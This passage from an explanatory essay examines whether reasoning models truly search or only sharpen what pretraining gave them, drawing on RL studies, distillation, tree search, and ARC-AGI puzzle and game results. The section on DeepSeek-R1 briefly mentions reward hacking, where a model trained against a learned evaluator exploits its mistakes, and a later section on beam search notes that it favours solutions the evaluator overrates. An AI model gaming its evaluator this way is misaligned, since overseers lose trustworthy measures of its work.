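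The method is test-time search that uses the model's own probabilities to evaluate chains of reasoning. Chollet's side can point out that searching over chains improved the answers without any change to the weights. The extra-computation side can reply that all the information came from the pretrained model, which only had to run for longer. The search is also limited because it gives higher scores to chains that are already likely under the model, so it cannot favour a correct solution that the model rates as improbable.

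That limit may explain why the method does badly on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AIME with a pretrained Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights. The method scored 9.6 percent on the 2024 problems and 13.8 percent on the 2025 ones, compared with 16.7 and 13.3 percent when the model always chose the most likely token. Reinforcement learning reached about 23 percent on both. Repetition was part of the problem, since the share of answers that ended in it roughly doubled to 13 percent. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a search for probable text can end up producing it.

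*Power-SMC* (2026) builds several candidates in parallel and matches the accuracy of the original search 7 to 40 times faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also speed up the search. They note that the sharpened distribution differs from the ordinary one mainly at a few uncertain points in the text, so they concentrate the rewriting there.

### A few decisions per answer

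In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps that reasoning models take into categories. They then had a pretrained model write the text while a reasoning model helped decide which kind of step should come next. To produce that kind of step, they added a vector to the pretrained model's internal state. The vector came from the pretrained model itself, so that model already had some way to represent the step.

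This hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the improvement for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but a very different share for models trained to imitate another model's chains. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training teach different things, and that a pretrained model can already perform many reasoning steps but doesn't use them at the right time.

Zhang and colleagues compared a trained model with its pretrained version token by token. They trained the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, after removing training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. Then they ran the pretrained and trained versions side by side on 120 AIME problems. The pretrained model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4 percent of positions,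 or roughly 250 tokens in a typical answer.

Those tokens raised the score from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the gain to the trained model's 19.3 percent. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent of that gain by itself. In one successful answer, the pretrained model added two counts to get 809 and would have started a new heading. The trained model's token was "Wait", and the text went on to check for double counting.

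The timing of "Wait" mattered more than the word itself. A rule that inserted it at fixed kinds of places cut the score to 4.5 percent. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

With more samples, the combination did better than either model alone.

| Samples per problem | Pretrained | Trained | Combined |
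|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The curves for the pretrained and trained models meet at 256 samples, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At that point, the combined system's lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the pretrained model could be chance. This suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its coverage indicates, because training also made its answers less varied.

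The weight changes made by reinforcement learning look simple in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Ye and colleagues trained models on the Countdown number puzzle and, every ten steps, reduced the change in each weight matrix to its single strongest pattern. Accuracy on new puzzles was only slightly lower than with ordinary training.

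But repeated sampling from the pretrained model might not reproduce even a small change. Suppose only 20 of the 250 borrowed tokens matter, and the pretrained model would choose each of them a quarter of the time. It would make all 20 choices only about once in a trillion attempts. Whether sampling could replace the change therefore depends on how many of those choices a correct answer needs, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure.

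### Distillation

Coverage clearly grows when a model learns from another model's reasoning. In distillation, a developer has a strong teacher model write solutions and trains a smaller student to predict them token by token. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning chains from R1. The distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of samples tested. A version trained by reinforcement learning showed the usual pattern, solving more problems than the original when given few samples but fewer when given many.

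The 7-billion-weight network was therefore large enough to solve more problems than it could after pretraining alone. But we can't tell from distillation where the new solutions came from. R1 is a far larger model with its own pretraining, and its chains can contain facts and methods that the student lacked, as well as habits that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning. To separate these two sources, researchers would have to run the same many-sample test on R1 and its own pretrained model, which Yue and colleagues didn't do.

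Distillation matters to Chollet's argument because the search can take place before the student is trained. If the teacher found a new combination by trial and error, the student gets it as training text and can later retrieve it. A student's success on a hard problem is therefore weak evidence that it built the solution at test time.

### A baseline that keeps moving

All these comparisons rely on the pretrained model to show what prediction alone can teach. That was more reasonable when reasoning chains were rare in pretraining text. Text collected since late 2024 can include chains that reasoning models wrote, and developers can also add model-generated solutions. A model pretrained on such text has already had some distillation from other models before the later training that these comparisons examine.

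The effect of "Alright" may be a sign of this. Zhang and colleagues describe such openings as cues from the training data, citing earlier work on Qwen3. One word could raise the score by a third of the total gain because it leads the model into a style of reasoning it has already learned to continue. Reinforcement learning that makes this style the default would look like pure sharpening, even if reinforcement learning on another model first produced the style.

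The studies also start from different models. Ye and colleagues avoided Qwen3 because its smaller models had been taught to reason by larger ones trained with reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues count a model distilled from R1 among their "base" models, and Ba and colleagues start from an R1-distilled model in their harder tests. A small gain over a distilled model is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to ordinary pretraining.

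Yue and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on this, because the curves also crossed for Llama 3.1, which came out before o1. A fair test of newer models would need pretraining text that researchers can inspect.

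## Explicit search compared with one long chain

Researchers can also keep a model's weights fixed and change how it uses computation on a problem. The model can write one long chain, many separate chains, or a tree of unfinished chains, with an evaluator choosing which to continue. On Chollet's view, with the same amount of computation, the tree should solve problems that one long chain misses, unless the model already searches well within that chain.

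### Tree of Thoughts

The best-known tree search over written reasoning, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), is older than reasoning models. The paper tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

The method splits a solution into three equations, each of which replaces two numbers with one. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 turns 4, 9, 10 and 13 into 4, 4 and 10. At each step, the language model GPT-4 proposes several equations. For each equation, it then judges three times whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". An ordinary program keeps the five best candidates, and GPT-4 continues from those. The table shows the results for 100 fairly hard games.

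| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer of 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one right answer in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree that keeps one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree that keeps five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after the first equation. For example, starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. An ordinary chain continues anyway, but the tree can drop this start after one step. The theory predicts this saving from step-by-step checking. GPT-4's weights were the same throughout.

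The budgets weren't clearly equal. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that the tree search visited about 70 partial solutions per game and called the model four times for each. That makes about 280 short calls, compared with 100 complete chains. The game also suits the method because it has only three steps and dead ends are fairly easy to recognise.

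GPT-4 needed an outside program to make it consider alternatives. Later models learned to consider them in their own text. In an experiment described below, a model with only 3 billion weights learned to solve about 60 percent of Countdown puzzles by writing a single chain. Countdown is a more general version of the same game, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

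DeepSeek's researchers tried two methods of this kind while developing R1 and abandoned both. One was a process reward model, a learned evaluator that scores each step of a chain. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping it. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels take too much work. Third, a model trained to get high scores from a learned evaluator starts to exploit the evaluator's mistakes (reward hacking).

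The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, a network that estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. The researchers trained both the language model and the value model on the solutions the search found, then planned to repeat the cycle, as AlphaZero does with games. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can continue a text by three tokens in 10^15 ways, so the researchers limited how many continuations the search could try at each point. This limit could leave the search stuck with mediocre solutions. The researchers also found it hard to train a value model precise enough to guide each step, so the cycle didn't produce steady improvement.

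Search failed here mainly as a training method. The researchers still thought tree search could improve answers at test time if a good value model already existed.

They also compared R1's long chains with voting and got a result similar to OpenAI's for o1. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711 tokens. A vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than one R1 chain but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. R1 still benefited from more attempts. It solved 79.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems with one sample and 90 percent at least once in 64 samples.

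### Guided trees and independent samples

A fairer test gives the same model and evaluator to both methods. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on competition mathematics with a version of Google's PaLM 2. Their evaluator estimated how likely an unfinished solution was to end in the right answer.

In the simpler method, best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and the evaluator chooses one. The main alternative was beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 possible first steps, the evaluator picks the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

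Beam search did much better than best-of-N when the budget was small. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 answers, and it often fell behind. On easy problems, beam search got worse with a larger budget, but it consistently beat best-of-N on moderately hard ones. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

Snell and colleagues attribute the decline to the evaluator. A stronger search is better at finding solutions that score highly, including ones the evaluator has overrated. Some of the solutions that beam search selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. A more elaborate search, which wrote a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate, generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget.

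The researchers also compared a smaller model given extra computation at test time with a model about 14 times as large. The smaller model could do better on easy and intermediate problems, but on the hardest ones the larger model was the better use of computation. In this study, then, search helped the model use abilities it already had but couldn't replace what more pretraining would have added.

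Later work is more favourable to guided search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when the researchers matched the search method to the model, the evaluator and the difficulty of the problem. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) changes how an AlphaZero-like search chooses and discards candidates, so that accuracy on school mathematics problems keeps improving as the search uses more computation. The evaluator remains the main constraint. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists among the requirements for tree search an evaluator that is at least 90 percent accurate.

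### One chain that backtracks, or many that don't

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares a search written out in one chain with independent attempts, using small models trained from scratch. The backtracking models learned from written records of a search program that followed one line of play until it failed, then returned to an earlier choice. The direct models learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the direct models wrote many separate answers, and a perfect checker picked out any correct one.

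The researchers gave both kinds of model the same amount of arithmetic, which is stricter than giving them the same number of tokens. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones in its chain, so longer chains require more arithmetic per token. Eight chains of 1,000 tokens involve about 4 million pairs of tokens, while one chain of 8,000 tokens involves about 32 million.

Independent attempts did better on Countdown with four numbers, but backtracking did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution has three steps, whereas these Sudoku grids have about 60 empty cells, and one early mistake can ruin a whole attempt.

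The Countdown result also reflects how the backtracking model learned. The search program it imitated solved only 57 percent of the puzzles, and the model copied the program's inefficient order of attempts. Making the model larger didn't help. When the researchers removed the last step of each search from the training records, the backtracking model had to work out that step internally, and it did about as well as the direct model.

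Reinforcement learning on the same Countdown puzzles then affected the two models differently. The backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70 percent, well above that of the program it had imitated, and its pattern of mistakes no longer resembled the program's. After the training, the direct model solved just over 40 percent of the test puzzles with one sample, but it could already solve all of those within 64 samples beforehand. Its answers also became less varied, so further samples helped less than before.

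The direct model shows the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found, while the backtracking model seems to have learned a better way to search. This is good evidence that a single chain can contain a useful search, and that training can improve that search beyond the examples. But the models were tiny (17 million weights for Countdown), and each was trained on only one game. The researchers also measured the backtracking model at different chain lengths instead of over many samples, so its earlier version might have matched it given enough attempts.

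With larger models, the better method can depend on whether the goal is to save tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-weight model on MATH-500 in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. Lengthening one chain used fewer tokens than voting to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach it up to 1.6 times faster because the separate chains run at the same time.

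A reasoning model can also attempt a problem again with its earlier answers in the context. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared this with independent attempts on AIME 2025 and a set of programming problems. Independent attempts did better for Qwen3, R1-Distill and Gemini 2.5 models.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why successive attempts did worse than independent ones, and the best explanation was a lack of variety. With several earlier solutions in their input, the models reasoned much less, sometimes for under 2,000 tokens on average, and often repeated themselves. On one problem, Qwen3 gave 147 in two successive solutions with almost the same wording, although the right answer was 735. The final vote or test-based choice used with independent attempts didn't explain the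 gap, which remained when successive attempts had the same step. Longer inputs weren't the cause either, since adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 63 percent.

When the researchers showed the models their errors on all the tests, including the normally hidden ones, successive attempts caught up with independent ones for two of the three models.

The study shows a weakness of searching in a single stream of text, since a model tends to stay close to what it has already written. It doesn't show that one long chain is worse for the same amount of computation, because it matched the number of solutions and not the number of tokens. Later attempts in a sequence were shorter, so the sequence received less computation.

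*CHART* (2026) finds a similar advantage for agents that look up information. With a budget of about 25 lookups, an agent that made several at once scored 4 points higher than one that made them one at a time. The difference is six questions out of 150, so it could be due to chance. The experiment also concerns looking up documents more than reasoning.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Qin and colleagues had a perfect checker, but programmers usually have only a limited set of unit tests, which a wrong program can pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured how often this happens. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem. They accepted the programs that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of those were right.

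Of the programs that passed the ordinary tests, a larger share were wrong when weaker models wrote them. This share, measured here on real programs, sets the ceiling in Iyengar's formula. Because of it, several of the models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote.

When accepting a wrong program caused harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. For some weak models it was zero, because any accepted program was too likely to be wrong.

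Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. The results also cast some doubt on earlier reported gains from sampling. If researchers use the same tests to choose programs and to grade them, wrong programs that pass count as successes.

### Where the habit of backtracking comes from

A model has to try alternatives in its chain before reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same Countdown training to two pretrained models with 3 billion weights each. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30 percent.

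The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking a result, backtracking, setting a smaller goal, and working backwards from the target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, working backwards might mean noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and then looking for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers, which leads to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama, especially checking and backtracking.

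Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, so the improvement came from learning the habits rather than the solutions. With meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent. Extra tokens therefore helped little unless the model had learned to use them to search.

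Continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical text selected for these habits had a similar effect. This supports Sanfilippo's view, though here pretraining supplied a method of search as well as facts and skills. The experiment covers only one game and two small models, so other habits may matter more for other tasks or models.

A model can also search more than its visible backtracking shows. Later in training, Qwen often stopped writing that a result was too high and just moved on to the next attempt. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds backtracking in models that reason through internal states instead of words. In 32 percent of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and later settled on another. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was correcting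 a superficial first choice.

### Searches that wander

A chain can backtrack without searching thoroughly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if it makes only valid moves, reaches a solution, and includes no unnecessary steps. They examined the chains of six reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

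The models often lost track of what they had tried. In one Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, repeated the same two failed ideas about 90 times on the same puzzle, until it ran out of tokens. Other chains skipped possibilities, returned to the wrong earlier point or ended in an answer that contradicted their own reasoning.

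Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show why such lapses matter more on deeper problems. Imagine a tree with d yes-or-no decisions and m solutions among its endpoints. At each decision, the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q. Its chance of finding at least one solution is then

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

If q is 95 percent and there are ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 10, but it succeeds about 57 percent of the time at a depth of 50 and 6 percent at 100. A test with shallow problems could therefore make an unreliable search look nearly perfect.

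To measure the decline, the researchers had the models list every different ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. For example, the letters A, A and B have three orderings: AAB, ABA and BAA. All six models missed more orderings as the lists grew, and smaller models got worse sooner.

The test is stricter than most reasoning tasks because it requires listing every possibility, whereas a good search for one solution skips most of them, as AlphaZero's does. The models tested are also well over a year old. Still, the repeated attempts are wasteful, and a program outside the model could prevent them by keeping a list of what the model had tried. Explicit search can therefore help even without a better evaluator.

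### How much of the gain comes from longer chains

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from longer chains. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Sonnet 3.7 started from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's accuracy at various output lengths and drew a line through the points. The vertical gap between the older model and this line, at the same output length, is the gain from using each token better. The rest comes from moving along the line to longer chains.

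| Test | Better use of each token | Longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier suggested that about half of the gain came from training and half from longer reasoning. They treated Sonnet 3.7's improvement with its reasoning switched off as the effect of training alone. Ord pointed out that even in this mode the model wrote about twice as much as the older model, so part of that improvement came from length.

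Ord's percentages depend on his guess about the starting model and on a straight trend line, which can't continue up to 100 percent. The gains from training and from longer chains are also hard to separate. Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long, so the gain from length comes partly from training. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with filler suggests that simply giving the older model more tokens would have achieved much less.

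*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later paper by Ord, estimates from OpenAI's results that 100 times as much computation per answer improves results as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. It concludes that most further gains from this kind of training would require much longer chains.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how such arguments treat rising costs. If a model spends ten times as much on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human work hasn't changed. Redwood Research would count a gain as inference scaling only if that relative cost rises. This distinction matters for predictions about longer tasks but doesn't affect Ord's three percentages, because he compared both models on the same problems. Those percentages fit either view of reasoning models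 because they don't separate tokens used to try alternatives from tokens used to carry out a familiar method.

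## Results on puzzles built to be new

Since the o3 preview's success on ARC in December 2024, developers have tried very different systems on the puzzles. Some search over written instructions, some use no language, and one has no neural network. Comparing them gives a rough idea of which features a solver needs, although most differ in several ways at once.

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions.

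### Searching over instructions in English

Jeremy Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a 2025 system that does openly what Chollet thought o3 did internally. The language model Grok-4 writes English instructions for solving a puzzle, and separate calls to Grok-4 carry them out.

The earlier puzzle about blue outlines can show how one cycle works. Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions, one of which might be "turn the black cell in the middle of the blue shape yellow". Another call to the model applies these instructions to the input grid of each example pair, as if it were the test grid, and the system compares the result with the correct output. This instruction works on the first pair, where the blue square has one black cell inside it. It fails on the second, where the outline surrounds three black cells and only the middle one changes colour. It therefore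 scores one solved pair, plus partial credit for the correct cells in the other.

If none of the 30 sets of instructions solves every pair, the system takes the best five and has Grok-4 revise each one separately. Each revision prompt includes the grids that the instructions produced, the correct grids and a text diagram of the differences. Here the diagram would mark two enclosed cells that stayed black, and the obvious repair is to colour every black cell inside the shape. If no revision is perfect, the system puts the five highest-scoring sets together in a last prompt to generate five new ones that combine their strengths. A puzzle gets at most 40 sets of instructions.

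The last stage comes closest to deliberate recombination, but Berman found that it didn't always beat revising one instruction at a time. Prompts with more than two sets of instructions often grew too long, and the extra material sometimes made the model's reasoning worse.

The system scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best language models alone scored 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at the time, so the search added a good deal to what Grok-4 could do by itself.

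Berman's earlier system, from December 2024, used the same method with Python functions and scored 53.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1. He gave up Python because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often turned into long, brittle code. Reasoning models also improved a great deal between the two systems, so the later system's higher score doesn't show that English is a better language for search.

A system that writes code has since scored 87.22 percent on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how several copies of an open model write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects and revises their answers.

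Chollet had worried that a program written in ordinary language needs a model to judge it. Berman's system avoids part of this problem by checking whether the output exactly matches the correct one, though a model still has to carry out the instructions and can make mistakes. This check is possible only because ARC supplies worked examples, which most real questions lack.

Berman, who built the most explicit search over English programs, thought the main obstacle was the model's reasoning. Among the more than 100,000 reasoning chains he had collected were cases where a model reasoned for 20 minutes, called an object symmetrical when it plainly wasn't, and failed to recognize the mistake even after being corrected. He believes that models learn logic separately for mathematics, code and other subjects, which leaves "dead reasoning zones" elsewhere. He expected further progress to come from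 training that makes reasoning consistent across subjects.

### Refinement loops around commercial models

ARC Prize (2025) uses the term "refinement loops" for systems like Berman's, which produce a candidate solution, get feedback on it, improve it and repeat. One of the clearest measurements comes from Poetiq, a start-up whose loop runs on top of commercial models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the model writes code, and the loop runs it, checks the results, prompts the model for corrections and combines several runs.

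On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent without changing its weights. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31, so the 23-point gain reflects both the loop and the extra computation. To separate their effects, someone would have to spend the same $31 per puzzle on independent answers from Gemini and choose among them by vote.

Johan Land, who built a solver for ARC-AGI-2, argues that the central difficulty is choosing among candidate answers, because a model can write fluent, consistent reasoning for a wrong answer. His system produces candidates separately through text, images and code, and a judge model then compares all the chains of reasoning in a single prompt. The system scored 72.9 percent at about $39 per puzzle. The judge reliably recovered right answers that only a minority of the candidates had given, which a majority vote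 would have discarded.

Commercial models then overtook these systems without a publicly visible refinement loop. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5 percent for GPT-5.6 the following July and 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 in November. This resembles the step from o1-ioi to o3 in programming contests, where a trained model outperformed a search designed by engineers. The parallel is uncertain, though, because ARC Prize had expected companies to build refinement loops into their services.

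ARC Prize also counts a long chain of thought as a refinement loop, since it gives the model room to explore and check. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which thinks for longer, used 138,000. A chain of 96 tokens leaves little room for trying alternatives, so Gemini 3 Pro's solution looks more like recognising a rule than searching for one. Longer reasoning doesn't always mean the puzzle needed a search.

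### Networks with no language

Several very small networks without ordinary pretraining do surprisingly well on ARC, which suggests that solving its puzzles doesn't require the facts and skills such pretraining provides.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a small language model. It stores a draft answer and a list of internal numbers that serves as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle and the draft, and then revises the draft. It can repeat this up to 16 times. TRM thus works in many sequential steps and records its progress, like a model writing a chain of thought, but it doesn't use words to do so.

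CompressARC, the system that Liao and Gu describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, uses no pretraining. It has only 76,000 weights, which start out random for every puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. The training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. In the outline puzzle, for example, "fill whatever the blue shape encloses" is shorter than a list of every yellow cell, and it also determines the missing output. The network adjusts its weights gradually until they encode a compact solution, rather than testing separate candidates.

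In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network learned to predict grids token by token, with a separate learned vector for each puzzle. It trained on the public training puzzles and on the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program that searches for short symbolic rules without a neural network. It changes and selects candidate rules over many rounds, guided by pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as objects. People can read every step of its reasoning. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time, which costs a small fraction of a cent.

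| System | Pretraining on text | Form of the solution | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman's search | Yes | English instructions | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| TRM | No | Network weights and internal state | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | No | Network weights | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | No | Network weights | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | No | Symbolic rules | not reported | 13.33% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some not, so small differences mean little. But the scores are high enough to show that a system can solve many unfamiliar puzzles without words or knowledge from the internet. TRM and CompressARC also do this without comparing many candidates. GPT-4o, despite its extensive pretraining, scored only 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

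These systems still have sources of knowledge. AlexNot's designers chose its pattern-matchers, and Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. This knowledge is narrow but fits ARC closely. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that this kind of reasoning requires language, but they don't show that a system can combine ideas without having any to start with.

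On the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Berman's system scored 37 percent of what it had scored on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 16 to 20 percent for TRM, CompressARC and Vakde's transformer. This might mean that broad knowledge and written instructions help most when rules interact. However, Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which is higher than Berman's score. Ordinary pretraining therefore isn't essential even for these puzzles, although the right practice material may be.

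Symbolic search and neural networks also solve different puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, which had scored 24 percent alone. NVARC trains a pretrained model on many synthetic puzzles, then uses test-time training to update its weights on the examples of the puzzle at hand. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. The two scores may come from different hidden puzzles, but the result suggests that explicit search can find rules that a trained network misses.

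### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It has to find out what the actions do, what the objects are and how to win. Each game has several levels. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people need the first time they play, so a model that wins by trying everything scores badly.

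When the games came out, the best verified model scored 0.51 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored under 1 percent. The foundation studied 160 of their runs and linked the low scores to three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, reached only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games.

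Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model receives. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

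OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got a much higher score with the same model. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of a game as a computer program. Schema checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened in the game so far, and has the model correct the program when a prediction fails. The model then plans its moves inside the program, where mistakes don't use up actions in the game. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games.

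Schema used the same weights as the model that had scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with better memory. This is strong evidence for Chollet's side, because explicitly building and testing a program for each game seems to have added much more than memory did. The comparison somewhat favours Schema, though, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while designing the harness.

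The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did not use Schema. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between calls and uses compaction, Astra scored up to 99.9 percent. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

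ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Schema had made GPT-5.6 Sol do something close to this, but Astra did it in its own text. This also resembles Chollet's description of a chain of thought that holds a newly assembled program. However, OpenAI's training data is secret, so nobody outside the company can tell how much practice Astra had on similar games.

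### Why keeping reasoning is not the same as searching

Suppose a game has a block that moves, a green tile and a closed gate. After ten actions, a model works out that touching the tile opens the gate and that the exit lies behind it. If the harness keeps that reasoning, the model can move the block to the gate. If the harness deletes it, the model still has a record of the ten moves but has to work out the rule again before the eleventh, unless its notes include the conclusion.

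The second model has only avoided repeating work. It hasn't considered more candidates, and nothing has scored one plan against another. A search would explore alternatives, such as several theories of what the green tile does, and use the game's response to choose among them. A model can do that with either harness, so the difference between Astra's two scores mostly measures the value of memory.

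The token counts support this reading, since a larger search would normally use more tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the runs both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. The effect of Astra's reasoning setting, which controls how much it thinks, also supports this reading.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapter that keeps reasoning |
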